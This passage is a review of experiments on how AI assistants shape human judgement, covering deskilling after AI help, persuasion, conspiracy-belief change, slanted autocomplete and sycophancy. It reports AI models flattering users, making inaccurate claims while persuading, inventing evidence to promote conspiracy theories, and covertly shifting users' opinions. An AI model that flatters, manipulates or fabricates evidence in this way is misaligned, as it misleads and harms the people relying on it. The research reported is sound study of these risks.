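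The assistant that asked questions did not clearly reduce any of these biases. It did make people more consistent when they judged two versions of a moral dilemma about killing one person to save five, but that may not be an improvement, since there may be good reasons to treat the two cases differently. People in these scenarios seem to have benefited more from receiving a good answer than from reflecting further, so the results are better evidence that AI advice improved their decisions than that it strengthened their own judgement.

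The groups also became less comparable as people dropped out. About 94% of people without an assistant finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary one and 65% of those whose assistant asked questions. BIT acknowledges that some of the effects could shrink a great deal or reverse if the people who dropped out would have answered very differently from those who finished. The choices were also hypothetical.

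### Useful advice that people trust less

People may think harder when an AI assistant disagrees with them. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. People performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their evaluations with a partisan assistant than with a neutral one. These benefits were greater when the assistant's views opposed their own.

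However, people underestimated this help from partisan assistants and overestimated it from neutral ones. These errors disappeared when people worked with two assistants whose biases lay on either side of their own views. Each assistant may have exposed weaknesses in the other's case, which would have helped people see why having both was useful.

This also bears on whom assistants serve, because a company that trains on users' ratings would tend not to choose the more helpful version. But the result does not mean that every bias is good for users. Someone who can recognise an assistant's political slant can argue with it, whereas the woman on the recruitment site has nothing to alert her if the assistant leaves out a rival's vacancy.

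### Why good advice may not reach the decision

An AI assistant that is able to produce the right answer can still fail to help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name the possible conditions and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

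When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in about a third of cases and chose the right action in about 44%. They did no better than people without the chatbots.

Much information was lost in the conversation because people left out important symptoms and did not always recognise or remember the chatbot's correct suggestions. This problem differs from both overreliance and distrust, and a more accurate model would not necessarily fix it. The models were GPT-4o and two others from 2024, so a newer assistant that asks better questions might do better. Researchers would have to test it with people to find out, because the models' scores on the full descriptions did little to predict the problem.

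*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and did better when creating something. They gained when people alone outperformed the AI, but lost when the AI was better.

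Most of these experiments used systems that predate today's assistants, so the averages do not describe current products. The last finding is still useful, because someone who is better than the AI at a task can probably also tell when it is wrong, while someone who is worse will often misjudge which answers to reject. As AI improves, more people will be worse than it at more tasks.

### What a single session leaves out

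All of these studies observed people over one short period, often less than an hour. Real mistakes may be too rare to study in that time. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, about 70% of people who ask it seven questions will see no mistakes. Researchers therefore plant errors or choose questions that the AI gets wrong, which makes the AI much less reliable than the one people are used to. These studies can measure how people respond to errors, but not how much harm errors do in ordinary use.

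Regular users may also learn that their assistant is good at contracts and poor at local bus times, and check it accordingly. Or months of good answers may lead them to stop checking. Shaw and Nave leave open which happens. In the fact-checking experiment, people saw the right answer after each of 30 statements and still did not weigh the advice correctly, but they might after a year of use. A single session also cannot show whether people still judge well without the assistant after long use, though BIT found no significant carry-over in either direction when people answered two similar problems without it at the end of the survey.

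The researchers in these experiments also chose the questions, nearly all of which had right answers. In ordinary life, a user decides what to ask and when to stop, and can sleep on the answer or discuss it with a friend. A longer study could give people an assistant for six months and plant harmless errors at a realistic rate. Someone who asked 20 questions a week and met an error in 5% of the answers would face about 26 errors, enough to see whether she caught more of them in the last month than in the first.

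## Experiments on what people can do after the AI is removed

Researchers test what people have learned or lost by letting them work with an AI, then taking it away and comparing them with people who never had it. Most of these experiments lasted a single session and tested people within minutes of removing the AI. They can detect missed practice and a reluctance to try, but they provide little evidence about skills that fade over months.

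### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, which grew from one step (5/6 − 1/3) to three. About half had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had been given each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems the window disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three without AI. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

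The table gives the results for the final three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment by Liu and colleagues | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

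The true gap in the first experiment is probably smaller than 16 points. To remove people who could not do fractions at all, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone but only six of the 191 who had the AI. If the two groups were equally able at the start, the AI group kept about 42 people who would have been removed had they worked alone. If those 42 solved, say, 20% of the final problems, the rest of the group solved about 68%, and the gap shrinks to five points.

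Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and designed the second experiment to remove it. They used three easy problems, which everyone did before the AI appeared, to decide whom to keep, and the two groups then lost nearly equal shares of people (11.7% and 12.9%). People without the AI also had a side panel, which showed solutions they had already seen, and they lost it when the other group lost the AI. The gap was now six points, or about one extra unsolved problem for every six people. The difference in skipping was small enough to be chance, so the evidence that AI makes people give up comes from the other two experiments.

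The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. People answered five questions with or without the AI, then three alone. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time. This experiment provides the best evidence that people gave up more readily after using the AI, though with only 168 participants, the true effect could range from slight to fairly large.

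A lower score after using AI need not mean that people lost an ability. People who worked alone had just practised on a dozen fraction problems, and those who copied the AI's answers may have scored lower because they missed that practice. They may also have been less willing to try, since they had just lost a helper and their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do, but they did not test either explanation. They also warn about the effects of years of use, extrapolating from sessions of 10 to 15 minutes.

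### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, people who had the AI reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the AI. This difference does not by itself show that asking for hints protects people.

But people chose whether to ask for hints, and those who did may have liked fractions more or been better at them. The 37 people who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for people who had no AI. Leaving the AI unused cannot teach anyone fractions, so most of that difference must come from differences between the people themselves. The groups scored about equally on the three problems at the start, but those were too easy to show much about who could later solve three-step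 problems. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) came closer to an answer because they decided which kind of help each student got. In their field experiment, high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT, with a guarded tutor that guided them without giving full solutions, or with no AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse on the exam that followed than students without AI, and did not notice that they had done worse. It also reports that the guarded tutor prevented this loss but did not raise students above the level of those who had practised without AI.

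### Programmers learning a new library

Copying may do more harm when the material is entirely new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers who had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several jobs at once. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year, and none knew Trio. They completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had used.

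Anthropic, where the researchers work, reports that the programmers with the AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. That gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer marks for the AI group, though press accounts call it "17% lower". The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging, which means finding out why code fails. People who coded by hand ran into three times as many errors during the tasks as those who used AI, according to the trade site PPC Land, and some of those errors matched topics in the quiz. They therefore got more practice at debugging, which the quiz tested, than the AI users did. Supervising an AI that writes code also requires debugging skill.

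As with the fractions, results varied with how people used the assistant. InfoQ reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. Some had it write the code and then checked that they understood the result, and they averaged 86%, according to PPC Land. Again, these are differences between people who chose their own methods, and only a handful of the about 26 people using the AI chose each one.

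### Practising cover letters with AI

In an October 2025 Gallup survey of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier, 63% that it makes them less smart, and 62% that it makes them learn less. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports this survey and three experiments with the opposite result for one kind of writing.

In the first experiment, 2,238 adults took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making the text easy to navigate. One group then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles at once, a second group practised without the tool, and a third did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI. Copying and pasting were disabled, and participants were offered a reward for doing well.

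People who had practised with the AI typed about a quarter as much as those who had practised alone and said they made less effort. Yet they wrote better letters in the test, by 0.38 standard deviations, which means the average person in the AI group did better than about 65% of those who had practised alone. The difference was just as large in another test the next day. People in the AI group did not overrate what they had learned. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two thirds predicted that practising alone would teach more.

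Practising alone was a weak comparison for the AI, because people who had done it wrote no better a day later than people who had not practised at all. Lira and colleagues therefore compared the AI with professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience and who rewrote each person's letter and commented on it. In this experiment, with 2,997 people, those who had used the AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the unaided test than those who had help from the editors. They outscored people who had searched Google for examples and tips by a wider margin.

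The last experiment suggests why. Some people only looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten, without being able to edit it. They improved as much as those who had practised with the tool, even though they spent over two minutes less and typed nothing. So the improvement came from seeing the example, and using the AI added nothing measurable to it.

The marking is a weak point in these results. GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool had been built to apply, so people who had seen the tool's work knew what would score well. Human markers agreed with GPT-4o about as well as with each other, which rules out the most serious problems with the scores but not this one. A separate group read pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview. They picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time, against 50% for people who had practised alone, and had no preference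 between the AI group and those taught by editors. If the woman who is thinking of leaving her job practised this way, she would probably write a somewhat better letter, but nobody tested whether she would choose better jobs to apply for.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that a rewritten letter shows how to write one, while an answer such as "35/48" doesn't show how to add fractions. Someone who compares her rambling first paragraph with a version half as long can see what to cut. Lira and colleagues make this point and doubt that their result extends to mathematics or programming. People in the fraction experiments could have asked GPT-5 to explain every step, but most didn't.

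The AI may have looked good in one experiment and bad in the other partly because the groups without it received such different help. People who did fractions alone saw a worked solution whenever they got a problem wrong, while people who practised letters alone received one suggestion for improvement and no model letter. Rewards may also have mattered, since they gave people a reason to try hard in the letter test but not in the fraction test.

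The timing of the test also matters, because immediate results reflect how tired or annoyed people are as well as what they have learned. The benefit of the AI letters lasted at least a day, but nobody knows whether the people who lost GPT-5 would have done worse on fractions the next morning. A later test could also show larger losses, because the benefits of effortful practice sometimes take time to appear. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* cites a study in which students who had to produce ideas before consulting an AI did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without AI.

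No experiment has varied all these things together. Maier and colleagues changed one of them in August 2026, when they gave fraction problems to 704 adults in Britain. Their assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only to people who asked for it. Fewer than 40% of people with the plain version of this assistant ever asked. On the test afterwards, everyone who had used the plain version solved 62% of the problems on average, and people who had never had AI solved 65%. That small gap fits the idea that the harm comes from being given bare answers. But the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the result does not contradict the six-point loss that Liu and colleagues found.

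### A month of judging the news

Telling true news from false is closer to everyday judgement than doing fractions is, because people have to decide what to believe from incomplete evidence. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recruited 67 people online in the United States and Britain and followed them through three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session people judged four headlines with pictures, half of them fabricated. They then discussed the same four with GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. At the end they judged new items alone.

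Discussing an item with the AI raised accuracy on it by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell from one session to the next, and was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The whole decline came from fabricated items. People did not get better at recognising real items, as they would have if they had just become more willing to believe everything.

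The paper puts this figure first, but it comes from the end of a 40-minute session, and Rani and colleagues accept that tiredness may explain part of it. Their other measure is better suited to lasting skill, because people judged those items at the start of each session, before any help from the AI that day. On that measure they scored 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, though the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about two. The study also had no comparison group that judged news for a month without AI, and such a group might also have grown bored and careless. The results are good evidence that a month of correct, well-argued help did not teach people to spot fakes, but much weaker evidence that it made them worse at it.

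The researchers also found that people tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own if the AI had often asked guiding questions in their conversations, and worse if it had given away the answer at the start. People who were already better at spotting fakes may have led the AI to ask more questions, so the pattern does not show that the questions taught them anything.

### The essay study with brain recordings

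Another MIT Media Lab study, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), is often cited as proof that ChatGPT harms the brain. In it, 54 students wrote essays while sensors on their heads recorded their brains' electrical activity. Eighteen wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with neither. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker coordination between brain regions than the other two groups and were less likely to be able to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. The researchers called the possible long-term result "cognitive debt", meaning that people save effort now but think less well later.

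Other researchers doubt how much the study can establish. Lira and colleagues observe that it did not test writing skill without AI, and Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples. In the last session, former ChatGPT users wrote without it and people who had written unaided could use it. This session bears most directly on later ability, but it had the fewest participants, with only 18 people returning.

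The brain recordings also have an innocent explanation, since people who are doing less work usually show less brain activity of the relevant kind. The recordings don't show whether those people could still do the work without help. People who did not compose every sentence of an essay can also be expected to have trouble quoting it. That may matter to a teacher who set the essay to help students remember the subject, but it is not evidence of a damaged memory.

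### Designs meant to keep people practising

Withholding answers, as the guarded mathematics tutor did, is the most direct way to make people practise. However, Maier and colleagues cite research in which this discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system, and other work in which users got round the restriction. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offer learning modes that favour guiding questions, but users have to choose them, and people in a hurry probably won't.

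Maier and colleagues instead tried telling people about their own reliance on the assistant. After each problem, some participants read a short note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for in the next problem. A chart showed how much of the working the assistant had done. The note did not tell participants to ask for less help, and they could still get the complete answer. Other participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they had asked for nothing more than guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the whole answer. Another group received both the feedback and the points.

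| Group in the experiment by Maier and colleagues | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the groups with AI, people who received feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, and those who didn't solved about 60%. Feedback made people who had asked for an answer less likely to ask for one again on the next problem (56% of the time instead of 70%), but it did not stop them from asking the first time. Points had no clear benefit. They made people use the assistant less for every purpose, including for guidance that might have taught them something.

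The evidence that feedback helps is thin, however. The result is statistically significant only because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect and tested for that direction alone. Feedback also only brought people back to about the level of those who had practised without AI. They did not feel they were working harder, but they had to read a note after every problem, which few people would tolerate for every email. An assistant that gives such feedback also has to keep a record of what its user can and cannot do, which a company could use for other purposes.

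Another approach makes people think before the AI starts. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds*, 297 people wrote professional briefs with an AI, for example on whether a city should give its staff a four-day week. After their first request, half of them saw panels with questions about who would read the brief, what it should achieve and how to divide the work. The AI wrote a draft only after that.

People who used the panels wrote slightly better briefs, scoring about 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale when an AI marked them. Human markers, who read a fifth of the briefs, saw a larger difference. The panel users kept a small advantage in a second task, when the panels were gone but everyone still had the AI, and they gave the AI clearer instructions. In a survey three days later, 65% of them could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, but only about half of the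 participants responded.

But people with the panels spent 28 minutes on the first brief instead of 16, found the work more demanding, felt less in control and rated the AI as less helpful. The experiment shows that people can learn to direct an assistant better, which is a useful skill, but it didn't test how well they write without one.

Such ratings give companies a reason to leave these designs out. Many people value an assistant for making work feel easier, even when it doesn't save them time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, people expected AI to save them more than a minute on short everyday tasks. It saved no time on the easy ones, but people still found the work less of an effort. A design that puts the effort back removes a benefit users notice in order to preserve a skill they may not miss until much later.

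### How long researchers followed people

None of these experiments found a clear difference in unaided skill after more than one day. The one-day difference came from the cover-letter tests and favoured AI. The three-day survey measured only whether people remembered a topic. In the false-news study, people came back after two weeks and judged items before using the AI again, but the change in their scores could have been due to chance. Kosmyna and colleagues spread their sessions over about four months, but only 18 people remained at the end.

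Records of doctors' and pupils' work cover longer periods but lack random assignment. To run an experiment of that length, researchers would have to keep a comparison group away from AI for months, which gets harder each year because most potential volunteers already use an assistant at work or at home.

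## Experiments on persuasion and flattery

An assistant can change what people believe even when they haven't asked it for advice. Researchers measure this by instructing an AI to argue for a position or take the user's side, then asking people what they think.

### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on argument, in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on an issue from a balanced set of 707. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they ended up about nine points closer to the model's position than people who had no such conversation.

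The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions to see what increased this shift.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
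| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so OpenAI's later training seems to explain the difference in their effects. The second row describes a scoring model much like a preference model, but it predicts changes of opinion instead of approval. At each turn the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the scoring model chose one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could therefore build a persuasive AI without a large developer's help.

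Giving the models personal information made them only slightly more persuasive, which counts against the fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring its arguments to them. But the models were given only people's opinions on the issue, their reasons and, in some versions, facts such as their age and party. An assistant that has stored months of private conversations has far more to draw on.

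Facts worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. The more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded, by about 0.3 points per claim, but the claims also became less reliable. An AI fact-checker, which agreed well with professional ones, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. It rated 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the researchers told the model to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings produces a shift of 15.9 points, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

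The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that tries to say as much as possible may run out of accurate things to say. So a company that trained an assistant only to change minds could make it less truthful without telling it to lie.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

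*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people skilled at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Three of the experiments used ten positions on British policy. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

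| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

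The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People might also be faster elsewhere, because the chat rules stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer. Canvassers could not use their voice or manner either. The experiments therefore show that AI beats experts at typed argument with strangers, which is also how people talk to assistants.

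They also provide evidence about listeners' judgement. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up, and they felt just as well informed. People who cannot tell which claims are false depend on whoever built and instructed the AI to keep it honest.

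In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who spoke to a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who spoke to the AI gave about 21p more.

### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

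The same ability can correct mistakes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed in a conspiracy theory to explain why, and an AI then argued against each person's reasons. Belief fell much more than researchers had expected from earlier attempts at correction. Many had assumed that such beliefs meet needs, such as belonging to a group, that evidence cannot address.

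*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why the method works by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first experiment, 1,290 American believers rated their confidence in a theory at an average of about 82 out of 100 before talking to GPT-4.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
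| AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI used no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly did worse. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so the other features may still matter a little. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 people, the standard conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points. Belief changed by only 1.4 points among people who discussed something unrelated. A single message tailored to the person's reasons achieved about 79% of the full conversation's effect.

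This is close to what Susser and colleagues call persuasion, because the AI gave people reasons they could evaluate, and the method still worked when they knew the AI's purpose. The effect was larger among people who trusted AI more, so some deference was probably involved, but it was still substantial among those who trusted AI less. Most people did not give up their theory. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to theories about current events, where there is usually less settled evidence to cite.

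Correcting one belief may not make someone better at judging the next claim. In the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, people judged news items more accurately after discussing them with an AI but did not learn to spot fakes on their own.

### The same model arguing the other way

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans across four experiments to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it, and allowed the AI to lie. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so its safeguards made little difference.

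One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant's certainty rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. The researchers then had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation, and it fell to 10%.

People in the first experiment rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger. It also raised their trust in AI more. They had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading AI was also the more agreeable one.

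Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people shifted their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued in favour. Corrections also worked well, leaving people about six points less convinced than at the start. When the researchers instructed the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, arguing for a theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

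The remaining 4.6 points suggest that a model can mislead people somewhat with mostly accurate claims, perhaps by leaving out other facts. The recruitment site could mislead the woman in the same way, even if everything its assistant told her about why people leave their jobs were true.

In all these conversations, an instruction that people could not see determined whether their beliefs became more or less accurate. Operators write instructions like these for commercial products, so it matters a great deal which ones a developer's model will refuse.

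### Writing assistants with a slant

An AI can also influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those without the assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with it. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they held the assistant's opinion.

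Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found the same in two further experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. The questions included whether felons should be allowed to vote and whether the death penalty should be illegal, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. As people typed, an AI assistant suggested continuations that always favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards that side, and most did not notice the bias. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale and adds that it occurred even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

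*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write with AI suggestions spend less time searching their memories for ideas and more time evaluating and developing the ideas on the screen. Someone who would have begun with her own experience of school tests may instead begin by judging a suggested sentence about fairness, which gets her thinking about fairness even if she rejects the sentence.

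Telling people about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Knowing that the AI was meant to change their minds did not clearly make conspiracy believers harder to persuade either. By contrast, people who had heard invented evidence for a conspiracy theory changed their minds when a second conversation refuted it claim by claim. A general warning may fail because people still don't know which of their thoughts to reconsider. Nobody has compared the two remedies on the same material, though, and a slanted suggestion that contains no false claim would be harder to refute.

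In the broader sense of the word, these assistants manipulated their users, since they pushed them towards one opinion under the guise of helping them type. The researchers created the slant on purpose, so the results do not show that commercial writing tools are slanted. They also asked for people's opinions soon after the writing, so it is unclear how long the shift lasts.

### How often models take the user's side

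A flattering assistant moves people further in the direction they already favour, which makes its influence harder for them to notice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 2025 preprint of the same title gave the figure as 50%.

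The figure seems to be a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers affirmed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so roughly 87% of the time, about 48 points more. These rates cover only answers that clearly took a side, about 885 of the 3,027 for a typical model, so a model that usually stayed neutral could still have a high score. The preprint reports that the findings held when the researchers also counted implicit approval. The human answers came from advice columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit, and these may be blunter than a friend's.

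Another test used a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the writer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one example reported by The Decoder, the writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

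Such cases show that models often withhold criticism that most readers of the forum would give, but not how biased the models are overall. The human rate is zero only because the researchers chose posts where the vote had gone against the writer, so any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the majority would seem lenient. A model that chose at random between the two verdicts would have sided with about half the writers. To separate flattery from ordinary disagreement, researchers would also need to test whether the models blamed people too rarely in posts where the vote had cleared the writer.

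The voters could also be wrong, because they read only one side of the story and share the norms of one online community. Cheng and colleagues found similar results using the judgements of paid online workers instead, so Reddit's norms are less likely to explain the finding.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not describe current assistants. Anthropic reported that it had halved sycophancy on relationship questions between two of its 2026 models, which suggests that rates can change quickly, though the company measured this itself.

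### Discussing a real quarrel with a flattering AI

To find out how flattery affects people, the researchers asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with an AI over eight turns. They randomly assigned each person to a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The flattering model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems did.

Afterwards, people rated how far they had been in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had talked to the flattering model averaged about 5.2, and the others about 4.2. The flattered group was also less willing to make amends, for example by apologising, averaging roughly 4.4 compared with 4.9, but was still fairly willing on average.

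In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as someone Reddit readers had blamed in a quarrel, then read a single reply. Flattery had larger effects here, raising people's sense of being right by 1.5 to 2 points and lowering their willingness to make amends by 1 to 1.5. This is probably because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about imagined ones.

The study compared an approving AI with a disapproving one. It had no neutral group because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The one-point gap could therefore come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both.

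Also, no one knew who had been at fault in the 800 quarrels. Some of the people the AI sided with were probably right, and an apology from someone who did nothing wrong doesn't show better judgement. But the researchers chose the AI's attitude at random, so it didn't depend on the facts of the quarrel, and it still changed people's view of their own conduct by about a point. This is the best evidence here that an assistant can influence judgement on questions with no agreed answer.

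The flattering model mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason. If so, an assistant could help just by asking what the other person would say about the quarrel. For example, if the woman who is thinking of resigning asks whether her manager was unfair, the assistant could ask her what the manager had been trying to achieve.

### Why people prefer the flattering version

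People in the live study rated the flattering model's replies about 9% higher in quality. Their trust in its competence and their trust in its integrity were each a little under half a point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Many participants called flattering models "objective" or "fair".

In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI rated the reply lower, but flattery changed their judgement of the quarrel about as much. A warmer, more human style also made no clear difference to how much flattery changed people's judgement.

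These ratings support the worry that companies teach assistants to flatter by training them on approval. The preference for flattery is modest, about half a point out of seven, but training can exaggerate it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. But the people in the live study were judging replies about their own conduct. Raters who compare answers to strangers' questions have less at stake and may like flattery less.

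Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, and they call for audits of models before release. Their evidence shows why users would be slow to leave a flattering assistant. But the alternative in the experiments was a model that disapproved of users, so the results don't show that people would reject every honest assistant. None of the experiments tested an assistant that took people's feelings seriously, pointed out one thing they had done wrong and let them judge for themselves.

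### From opinions and intentions to conduct

Most of these experiments measured what people said they thought or would do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also measured what people did. In two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, an AI tried to persuade people to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

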